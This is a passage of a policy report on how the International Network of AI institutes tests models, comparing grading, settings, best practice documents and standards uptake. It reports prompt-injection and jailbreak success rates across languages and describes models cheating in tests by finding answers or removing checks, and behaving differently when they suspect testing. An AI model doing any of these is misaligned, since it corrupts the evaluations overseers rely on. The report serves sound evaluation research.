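They also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for current models. Easy tests leave little room for scores to differ, so the gaps could well be larger on harder ones.

### Translation

Only the US institute ran the pilot's 14-language test, so the test provides no evidence that the institutes get the same results. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have made the test harder in the other languages.

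*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, in which Singapore ran 699 English prompts and more than 6,000 new translations on two models. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10–15% of it.

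The gap between Japanese and English was much larger for prompt injection. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%.

Some differences between languages may come from translation, though. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", which makes the request sound harmless. Another prompt asked for a Spanish translation of the English word "Hello", but the Malay version had "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. Some of the Telugu prompts had gone through two translations, from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any error in the first could carry over into the second.

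Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, not from the graders' judgement. This is reassuring about the graders, but translation errors could still have caused some of the mismatches, because a mistranslated prompt also changes what a model writes.

Translation problems can even make an agent look safer than it is. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the agent exercise, in which some tasks hid an attacker's instruction in material the agent had to read. Canada's testers found that these attacks were less likely to work in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents weren't good enough at Farsi to follow the attacker's instruction, since failures to use tools were also much more common in Farsi.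 If so, the agents will become more vulnerable to these attacks in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

### People and AI as graders

An AI grader is fast and cheap, but people often disagree with its grades. In the multilingual exercise, they disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean.

Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 responses from one model. People judged 81 of them unacceptable. The AI grader flagged 41 of those 81 and no others. It also recognised only 67 of the 152 responses that people counted as refusals. The AI grader's results therefore give an acceptability rate of 90% and a refusal rate of 17%, compared with 80% and 38% when people did the grading.

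Across the languages, the human and AI graders disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The AI grader often accepted these responses because of the warning. The true disagreement may have been larger than measured, because the human graders could see the AI grader's verdict while they worked. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the AI verdicts off the main grading sheet.

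Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a series of actions. In the fraud and data-leak tests, each agent had a set of simulated tools and 156 tasks per language. The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks, and the smaller one passed 23%. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

An overall score can hide this disagreement completely. Japan's institute compared human and AI grading of one agent's work in English. Its percentages correspond to the following counts:

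| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| The user's request is harmless, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the material | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| The user's request is harmless, but the agent could handle it unsafely | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The AI grader disagreed with people on at least 30 tasks, yet both totals give a pass rate of 56.4%. The AI was too lenient when the user was malicious and too strict when the attacker was someone else. These errors happened to cancel out, so the overall score doesn't show them. The overall score also combines tasks where a pass means refusing with tasks where it means doing the work, which is why France's testers recommended separate pass rates for each type of task.

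Human judgments vary too. In the multilingual exercise, four Korean reviewers disagreed on several responses, and sometimes a reviewer gave a different verdict on a second reading. In the agent exercise, testers had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian, Korean and French sections also give different pass rates for the larger agent in English (57.1%, 59.5% and 60%), although they probably describe the same runs. The institutes may have differed in how they counted runs that nobody could classify.

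### Settings, luck and broken tasks

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests in the agent exercise, using 40 tasks from a set called Cybench and 79 from one called Intercode. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so grading requires no judgement. The Network published the results when its members met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission.

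The testers gave two agents ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) produced almost no extra successes. Removing one tool usually lowered scores only slightly because the agents found other ways to do the tasks, though they used far more tokens. Two alternative prompts lowered Intercode scores by 0.9 to 5.7 points, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

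The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one agent's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other's changed much less. The sensitive agent is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the list of key findings. The detailed results are the better source for choosing a temperature for either model. Seah and colleagues recommend trying settings on a few tasks before a full test, which is sensible when two models react so differently.

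Luck had a large effect on the scores. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The other agent did so on 49% of the tasks. With one prompt, the standard deviation of the score between attempts reached 5.5 points. Two institutes using identical methods could therefore easily get scores more than five points apart if each attempted every task only once. In the pilot, three institutes looked for a fault in their code after seeing a gap of about that size.

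Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off, so five attempts would be a reasonable minimum for similar tests. The fraud and data-leak results come from a single run for each model and language, so small differences between languages in those results mean very little.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's. The agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway, and a more capable agent could probably have found another way to solve them.

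Faults like these limit how much agreement can prove, because two institutes that run the same faulty task with the same software will tend to get the same wrong score. In the hacking part of the multilingual exercise, the members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, a British tool, which saved them a lot of time when they reviewed the results. But sharing software also makes the institutes' results less independent. The agent exercise used the US institute's version of Cybench even though that institute took no part.

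### Who repeated the tests

To find out whether institutes agree, at least two of them have to run the same test and publish both results. Institutes did this in the pilot for GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. The later exercises were larger but provide much less evidence of this kind.

In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, and the other members mostly translated prompts and graded responses. A difference between Korean and French scores therefore reflects the model, the translation or the graders, and doesn't show whether two institutes would get the same result. Singapore repeated the tests in English and Japanese and considered the runs "sufficiently consistent", but gave no figure. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on different computing set-ups. Comparing their scores with Singapore's could have provided the best evidence since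 the pilot, but the main findings don't include that comparison.

The agent exercise has a similar gap. Three institutes ran the hacking tests from a common starting point, but the main results are broken down by model and setting, not by institute.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, criticises the division of labour in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but it didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and the study found no record that it had a right to do so. The criticism applies slightly less to the agent exercise, because Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for it, though Singapore still ran them. The division of labour also matters for accuracy, because if Singapore had made a mistake in the Kiswahili tests like the one it made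 with GSM8K, Kenya could have looked for it only in Singapore's output.

No report of a fourth exercise by the whole Network has turned up. Singapore AISI has published a report on a smaller joint test with South Korea, in which agents carried out 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. Some agents finished the work correctly but mishandled private data along the way, so a test that checked only the finished work would have missed the problem.

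A better test of agreement would take fairly little effort. Two institutes would use the same written protocol to test the same model, without sharing code, and publish both scores before discussing them. This would show whether an assessment is reproducible, as the 2024 joint statement recommends. It would also show whether a protocol based on the 2026 best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is detailed enough for outsiders to use. The pilot came closest to this design, but its three teams met every week during testing.

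## What has the Network agreed since 2024?

Since the joint statement, the Network has mainly agreed on how to run one kind of test, the automated evaluation of language models. In February 2026 it published eight areas of consensus on evaluation, and in July it published a 20-page best practice document on automated evaluation. The July document is far more specific than anything the members had agreed before, but much narrower in scope.

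### A new name and two accounts of the purpose

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed the new name there and made the UK the Network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the removal of "safety" as part of a trend. The American institute had dropped the word from its name six months earlier, and the British one had become the AI Security Institute.

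The new name describes an activity, measurement, whereas the old one described the members by their aim, safety. People could reasonably expect a network of safety institutes to have a view on whether a model is safe enough, but a network for measurement can do its job well without one.

The British and American governments describe that job differently. In its December announcement, the UK government emphasised public trust, which it expects to speed up AI adoption and so bring innovation and jobs. It also wanted the science of testing to keep pace with the technology. In February, NIST pointed out that the US institute had founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. It said the Americans take part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that they will continue to advocate for US interests.

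The British announcement names no rivals, and the American one doesn't mention public trust. Neither describes preventing serious harm as the Network's purpose. This probably matters little for the technical work, because two governments with different motives can still agree on how to count right answers. It would matter more if the members tried to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

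### The consensus of February 2026

The members published the results of the San Diego talks on 13 February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute AISI, lists eight areas of agreement.

| Area | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what a test is for before developing or running it, and state this in the report |
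| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the test and the analysis |
| Settings that suit the test | Measure the model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective |
| Quality assurance | Check for serious problems, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation separately, including any capability elicitation |
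| Readable findings | Make the main results clear to non-specialists, without leaving out the technical detail |
| Validity | Give uncertainty estimates, and design tests with real use in mind |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance and safeguards vary between them |

It also lists five open questions:

- Should evaluations use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm?
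- What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are short?
- What information should they share, and what should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems, as opposed to models?

The list keeps transparency and reproducibility from the six qualities in the 2024 statement and adds some practical detail on both. It has no clear counterpart to "multistakeholder" or "iterative". For example, it doesn't mention monitoring a model after release, which was one of the few things in the joint statement that an outsider could check.

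The most surprising open question is the first, whether evaluators should use risk models at all. In AI 800-1, the US institute made threat profiles, a kind of risk model, one of the first things a developer should write. A year later, the members and the companies they consulted still hadn't settled the question. AISI reports the objection that some evaluations, such as a run of a public benchmark, don't measure risk. That is true, but the members could have recommended risk models only for evaluations that support a claim about risk, such as a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

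NIST calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, while the British text describes it as a consensus on AI evaluation in general. The American description is more cautious and fits better with what the Network did next.

By July, three members had published their own answers to three of the open questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

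- **Singapore, on testing whole systems:** Evaluators should identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and representative data, and choose measures that reflect both the outcome and how the system reached it. They should combine fixed rules, AI graders and people.
- **Canada, on sharing information:** Evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods. They should withhold details such as test data on weapons or cyberattacks, and successful ways around safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data.
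- **France, on priorities:** Evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, and which results would change it. Then they should start with light tests and go further only if those find something.

The Canadian answer, at least as summarized, is stricter than the joint statement, which also accepted commercial considerations as a reason for withholding details. But these are the views of individual members. The British summary mentions no answer to the questions about risk models and report templates.

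### What to measure, and with which benchmark

The best practice document came out in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and grade the answers with software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects automated tests to be among the first new evaluators run.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example hires a small testing firm to compare two models for its customer assistant. The details and numbers here are invented. The firm would go through the document's steps as follows.

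First, the bank establishes why it is testing. It wants to choose between two models, so the comparison between them matters more than either score alone.

Next, the firm defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability it wants to measure. "Answers customers' questions about fees and card rules correctly, given the bank's price list" is better than the vague "good at banking" because it limits what anyone can claim from the result. If the ability has parts, such as finding the right fee and then calculating the total, the firm should measure them separately, because a model that fails at arithmetic needs a different remedy from one that misreads the price list.

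The firm then considers whether its test would measure that construct. This is called construct validity, and it is easy to get wrong. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US institute. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. The best models got about 67% of the dual-use questions right. But a novice's uplift also depends on what that person could have found without the model and whether they could follow the answer, so an accuracy score is only indirect evidence of it. Under the Network's guidance, an evaluator who based a claim about uplift on such a score would have to explain how accuracy relates to uplift.

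To find a benchmark, the firm surveys the public ones, many of which come installed in free testing software such as Inspect, from the UK, and Moonshot, from Singapore. For each candidate, it documents what the benchmark claims to measure and, where possible, reads some of the questions. It checks several other things too:

- **Difficulty:** If both models score 98%, the benchmark can't separate them. The Network calls such a test "saturated".
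- **Baseline:** A score of 85% is hard to interpret unless the firm knows how the bank's human staff would do.
- **Contamination:** A model may have seen public questions in training. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk.
- **Size and variety:** A few questions of the same type support only weak conclusions.

The Network also wants evaluators to decide separately whether to automate grading. A firm that has already chosen to use software will be tempted to measure whatever software can easily score. In the bank's case, software can check whether the model gave the right fee, but it is less able to judge whether a worried customer could understand the explanation. If the firm uses an AI grader for this, it should compare a representative sample of the grades with human judgements, because people often disagreed with AI graders in the joint exercises.

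### The protocol, and the rule of three sets

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the choice of questions, the wording of prompts and the scoring. The Network suggests three principles for designing it. Results should be comparable, the conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable.

When comparing two models, the bank should always grade their answers in the same way, but it doesn't necessarily have to give them the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one may be a poor one for the other. If the bank plans to write a prompt for whichever model it chooses, a fair comparison uses a good prompt for each.

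The firm's next task is capability elicitation, where the main danger is fooling itself. Suppose it tries 20 equally good prompts whose scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it reports the best of the 20 scores, it will overstate the true figure by about 5.6 points on average.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. The Network describes failure to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. It recommends three sets that don't overlap. For a benchmark of 200 questions, the split might be:

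| Set | Recommended size | Out of 200 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few items, such as 2–5 | 5 | Try things out by hand and read the answers |
| Tuning | Typically 70–80% | 150 | Compare prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | Typically 20–30% | 45 | Produce the final score, after tuning is complete |

The two percentage ranges would give 140–160 questions for tuning and 40–60 for evaluation. The exploratory questions must come from one of these shares. The firm must not look at the 45 evaluation questions while tuning, and it should record how it allocated the questions and why.

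In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. It says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is what typically matters, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark needn't use 70–80% of it for tuning. With 10,000 questions, for instance, the firm could still tune on 150 and keep almost all the rest for the final score.

The footnote doesn't mention the opposite problem, which is that a small benchmark leaves too few questions for the final score. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly

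1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a model gets 36 of the 45 questions right, its score is 80%, plus or minus 11.7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between two fairly similar models. A score of 80% on all 200 questions would have a margin of 5.5 points, but the firm would have tuned its prompts on most of them.

Elsewhere in the document, the Network recommends power analysis, which calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Even estimating a single score of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The firm might do better to reverse the shares, tuning on 45 questions and evaluating on 150, which gives a margin of 6.4 points. It would be more likely to pick a slightly inferior prompt, but it would know more about how well that prompt works. The guidance allows this because the percentages are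 only a starting point. A new evaluator who copied them without doing the calculation would keep the tuning and evaluation questions separate but could end up with too few evaluation questions, making the result nearly useless.

The firm should also record the settings it tried and discarded, whether the models' safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran each model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so the firm should ask each question several times.

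### Code, logs and debugging

The advice on code is standard software practice. Evaluators should number each version of a test so that they can trace any result to the version that produced it. They should also build the test from interchangeable parts and document its known limitations.

The firm should start the test with a small batch to catch mistakes before the full run. It should keep every input and output, including the AI grader's, along with the model version, the exact state of the code and all the settings. It should also label each log as debugging, development or final test. Otherwise, someone could mistake a trial run for a result, or choose the best run and present it as the final one.

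An outsider would need these records to find out why two institutes got different scores. The teams in the first joint exercise found out why theirs differed by comparing their code.

The last step is debugging, which the Network treats as continuous work. An evaluator should read transcripts, especially of failures, and look for several kinds of problem:

- **Cheating:** A model may look up the answers online, find a solution file or remove a check that it would fail. Evaluators can block internet access where the test doesn't need it, isolate the test environment and scan transcripts for signs of cheating.
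- **Awareness of the test:** A model may behave differently if something suggests that it is being tested. Some models write that they suspect a test, and evaluators should report this. A model that writes nothing of the kind may still have noticed.
- **A degraded model:** A provider may be running a compressed or badly configured version. Evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

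Comparing results with the developer's scores is useful but can introduce a bias. A firm that looks for faults only when its score differs from the developer's will miss faults that make the two scores agree. Over many tests, its results will move towards what developers claim. The firm could avoid this by checking some of the results that match just as carefully.

### How much rests on NIST AI 800-2

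Much of the structure of the Network's document comes from NIST AI 800-2. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI systems and for third-party evaluators. The draft reflects the institute's experience of testing advanced models with American AI companies, and it also covers agent systems.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice, so readers can match the two texts.

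| Stage | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and choice of test | Practices 1.1 and 1.2: define objectives, then select benchmarks that meet them | Part B: the same two steps in the same order |
| Protocol | Practice 2.1: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation | Part C.1: the first three are design principles, and the fourth becomes a separate step called capability elicitation |
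| Running the test | Practices 2.3 and 2.4: track results and debug | Parts C.3 and C.4: the same two steps in the same order |
| Results | Practices 3.1 to 3.3: statistical analysis, sharing data and making qualified claims | No equivalent part |

The Network's document refers to AI 800-2 ten times in its main text, mostly to direct readers to more detail, so it works partly as an introduction to the American document. NIST's claim that the international consensus reflects the US institute's own work is fair, though not very diplomatic.

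Other members contributed too. The three-set rule draws on British guidance about capability elicitation, and several passages refer readers to a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications. But the 27-item bibliography omits both of Japan's guides, AI 800-1 and the 2024 joint statement.

Relying on AI 800-2 is risky because it is still a draft. No final version had turned up by late November 2026, and the Network's July bibliography lists the initial public draft. If NIST changes the draft substantially, as it did with AI 800-1, some of the ten references may no longer lead to the advice the Network meant to cite. Readers may also struggle to learn the reasons for any changes, since NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received.

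### Accuracy and reliability

The Princeton comment praised the draft's structure but said it paid too little attention to reliability. An average score can hide whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones each time.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks, five times each. Agent A always succeeds at 70 of them and always fails at the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Their average scores are the same, but other ways of counting give very different results:

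| Share of tasks with | Agent A | Agent B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
| At least three successes | 70% | 84% |
| Five successes | 70% | 17% |

A company could use Agent A safely by keeping it away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but the company would never know when Agent B was about to fail. However, Agent B may be more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

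Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They wanted NIST to make reliability a design principle and test it with repeated runs, reworded prompts and deliberate faults in the test environment. They also wanted reports to show how severe failures were, because an agent that returns an answer in the wrong format and one that deletes a customer database each count as one failure.

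The researchers acknowledge that their findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks, and they tested no models from 2026. Their method also costs more, since five runs cost roughly five times as much as one. Still, the criticism seems right, and it partly applies to the Network's document. The Network recommends repeated trials mainly to reduce uncertainty. It warns evaluators that different ways of combining attempts measure different things, and it suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, but it lets them choose which method to use.

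NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents the separate publication NIST AI 800-3, includes a similar finding. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging logical arguments. On the tables, their results were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. The tables were therefore a bit more like Agent A's tasks and the arguments more like Agent B's.

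In AI 800-3, NIST also distinguishes two things a score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions, which is usually what people want to know. Generalised accuracy is less certain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If a tester asks *n* questions *k* times each, the variance of the generalised score is about

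*B* ÷ *n* + *W* ÷ (*nk*)

Here *B* is the variation in success rates between questions, and *W* is the variation between attempts at the same question. Only the second term counts for benchmark accuracy. Suppose the bank's testing firm asks each of its 45 questions five times, *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.06. The margin of error is then about 3.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 9.8 points for generalised accuracy. The firm could truthfully report either, but the bank needs the larger one to judge how well the model might answer its customers' future questions. Asking the same 45 questions another hundred times would hardly reduce that larger margin.

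NIST recommends a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and can narrow the margin somewhat, though it requires more assumptions. When NIST applied the method to results from 22 models, it found that the difficulty labels people had given to a set of science questions did not reliably match how difficult the questions were for the models. The Network suggests checking a benchmark's intended difficulty, among other details. Evaluators who choose a benchmark on that basis should therefore also look at some actual scores.

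### What the Network left out

The July document does not cover how to interpret results. The Network recommends reporting uncertainty, but oddly puts this in the list of common problems for debugging. A firm could follow every step and still tell the bank that one model is better because it scored 82% and the other scored 80%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also excludes the following:

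- red teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- evaluations of agents, although many of the practices apply to them as well;
- human uplift studies;
- assessments of professional-level skill that need expert judgement;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test;
- advice on building new tests.

It says future publications may cover some of these, and for several it refers readers to other organisations' work.

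The gap is large for anyone assessing dangerous capabilities. In the phishing example, the document would help a developer with the first cheap tests under Objective 4 of AI 800-1, but not with red teaming or uplift studies. The exclusion of agents was also badly timed, because the document came out in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins during tests. The Network's advice to isolate the test environment is relevant to such cases, but the document gives it in its discussion of cheating, as a way to keep scores valid.

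### Measurement first, or the hard questions dropped?

One defence of the Network's new course is that governments can't sensibly regulate what they can't measure. Finlay (2026), who heads the Partnership on AI, makes a version of this argument in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She calls the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits, and compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car.

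The joint tests support this view. They showed that the institutes' methods can put the same model on opposite sides of a limit, and a shared limit would mean little as long as this can happen. The Network's technical work has also continued since visible activity on its risk assessment track stopped.

The opposing view is that the members have replaced a difficult question with an easier one. In May 2024 their governments planned to agree on thresholds for severe risk. By 2026, the Network was publishing advice on numbering versions of code, and it considered the use of risk models an open question. Finlay's comparison also works against the defence. Setting a speed limit means deciding how much danger to accept in return for faster travel. Measurements such as crash tests don't settle that, and better speedometers only make the limit enforceable once it has been chosen.

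Measurement may well have to come before thresholds, but that doesn't explain most of the exclusions, because red teaming, uplift studies and tests of agents are measurements too. A better explanation is that the Network started with the easiest kind of test and with the new evaluators who would need the most help. That is a sensible way to begin, and it produced something a small firm could use immediately, unlike the joint statement, but it would not excuse never producing the harder documents.

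The US institute and its parent agency have done much of the work on the missing subjects alone. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, an August draft with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. In November, NIST opened the draft on uplift for comment. The Network could later adapt these drafts as it adapted AI 800-2, though this would give the Americans even more influence over the common text.

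The Network itself has chosen agents as its next priority, according to AISI. The published plans don't mention risk thresholds.

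## Is anyone using these documents as standards?

The clearest user of the institutes' guidance is the Network, another group of institutes, which based much of its best practice document on AI 800-2, the US draft on automated evaluation. There is little evidence of use outside the institutes, and most of it comes from Japan. None of the texts has visibly contributed to a formal standard, although NIST has a project to produce early drafts of such standards.

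This evidence comes from NIST's standards papers and slides, the Network's bibliography, Japanese industry material and policy research. It doesn't include a systematic check of developers' safety frameworks, system cards (the reports companies publish with new models), Japanese government rules or SC 42's working papers. The guidance may be used there, and the lack of examples here is weak evidence that it isn't.

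### Citations, claims and checks

Suppose the developer from the phishing example mentions AI 800-1 in its system card. Saying that it "drew on" the draft is a citation, which shows only that someone at the company knew about it. Saying that it prepared threat profiles, as Practice 1.2 suggests, is a claim, which is more useful because it could be false. An outside check would require someone with no stake in the release to ask for the profiles and report whether they existed and were any good.

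A claim to follow AI 800-1 as a whole would be nearly impossible to refute, because a developer may replace any practice with an alternative. Formal standards deal with this problem by giving a few verbs fixed meanings. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains the ISO/IEC convention: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. No one has to adopt a voluntary standard, even one that uses "shall", but a company that claims to conform to it and has skipped a requirement has made a false claim.

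Companies have some reason to cite guidance even if nobody checks whether they follow it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer could add AI 800-1 to that description with almost no effort, so a citation there would be weak evidence that the draft had changed what the developer does.

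A link to the EU's code of practice would matter more, because the code is tied to binding law. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the AI Office might draw on the Network's work for the code if it judged that work mature enough. But when the code was due in May 2025, the Network's only agreed text on risk assessment was the two-page joint statement, which had few procedures to borrow. There is evidence that the code influenced the Network instead, since the Network's July 2026 document refers to the code's conditions for evaluations. A company that kept the logs this document recommends could offer them to the AI Office as evidence that its tests were reproducible. If the AI Office routinely accepted such evidence, the document would start to work like a standard, but there is no sign yet that the Office does so.

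### The four tests applied

| Document | Specific enough to check | Maintained | Used by others | Feeds a formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Partly: it lists records to keep | Probably not | Open question | No link shown |
| Japan's evaluation guide | Weakly: questions without pass marks | Yes | A little, in Japan | No link shown |
| Japan's red-teaming guide | Mostly: steps and example documents | One revision, in March 2025 | Only a trial by its publisher | No link shown |
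| Joint statement | On records and repetition | No | Open question | No link shown |
| AI 800-2 | In places | Still a first draft | Yes, by the Network | Too early to tell |
| Network's best practice document | In places | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

AI 800-1 is reasonably specific, but NIST seems to have stopped paying attention to it. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, which covers monitoring AI systems after release, but not AI 800-1. It also listed planned guidelines on securing agents and on preventing distillation, which here means training a rival model on another model's answers. The slide was about evaluation, so the omission doesn't prove that NIST has dropped the draft. But AI 800-1 has an objective on measuring risk, so the slide would have been an obvious place to list it.

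The numbering of NIST's newest drafts also hints that its draft on uplift may be taking AI 800-1's place in the catalogue. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, previously numbered AI 100-2, as SP 2400-102. If NIST is renumbering its other documents in the same way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, which is the number NIST gave the uplift draft two weeks later. However, a number is weak evidence of what NIST intends, and the uplift draft's title covers only part of AI 800-1's subject.

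Japan's evaluation guide has the best evidence of attention from industry. Taguchi and Itoh, the engineers who called it highly abstract, provide stronger evidence than most citations because they had evidently read it closely enough to see what was missing. The healthcare edition is better evidence still, because companies in one industry wanted a version they could apply, although the institute wrote it with their help. Neither case includes a company that claims to have met the guide or an outsider who checked whether one had.

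The only evidence that anyone has used the red-teaming guide is the exercise the institute ran to test its own method. One exercise by a team that had no part in writing the guide would be stronger evidence than several more trials by the institute.

The joint statement has the weakest record of use. Less than two years later, the ten members behind it left it out of the bibliography of their own best practice document. Some of its ideas appear in the consensus of February 2026, so it may have had some influence, but an outsider can't trace that through citations.

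AI 800-2 comes closest to an early standard, although its clearest user is a group that includes its own publisher. Government buyers could use it next. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to help them make decisions about buying and deploying AI. In its March slides, NIST linked AI 800-2 to an instruction in the administration's AI Action Plan to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

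Procurement can turn guidance into a working standard without a vote. If a department accepted only test scores produced under AI 800-2, suppliers would follow the draft to win the contract, and the department would have a reason to check that they had. There is no evidence that a department has done this, and a first draft would be awkward to put in a contract because it may still change.

### How a zero draft reaches a standards body

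NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz describes it as a "pre-standardization effort" meant to feed into formal standards. According to NIST, people wanted AI standards quickly but also wanted contributions from many kinds of experts who don't normally take part in standards work. The project responds to both complaints, which are hard to address together.

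NIST's solution is to do much of the drafting before the formal process begins:

1. It proposes topics and asks the public which matter most.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic and invites comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

The proposal for the current drafts goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the normal ISO/IEC process begins and the text can change a lot. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor to a national body, and it doesn't expect to maintain the document, according to its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025).

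That handover is the main attraction of the route, because the text would no longer depend on one agency's interest in it. But a committee could reject the proposal, and NIST would then have to decide whether to keep working on a text it had planned to hand over.

NIST offered four topics and chose two: documentation of AI datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI. It postponed both terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. Managing misuse risk, the subject of AI 800-1, wasn't among the four.

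### What the project has produced

By the end of July 2026, the project had produced one full draft, on documentation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the pilot's first document, with comments due by 16 September. On testing, the project had produced only the outline NIST published in July 2025.

The documentation draft contains templates for describing a dataset or model to the public. They have seven main fields for datasets and eight for models, including intended use, training, evaluation and monitoring. Only the field that identifies the dataset or model is required.

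A more detailed "default profile" adds subfields and a few more requirements, such as a short description of the model. It recommends that companies publish their evaluation methods and results. Descriptions of uncertainty in the results and of how much access outside evaluators had are optional. Very little in the draft falls under the binding verb "shall", so a developer could conform to it without publishing any test results.

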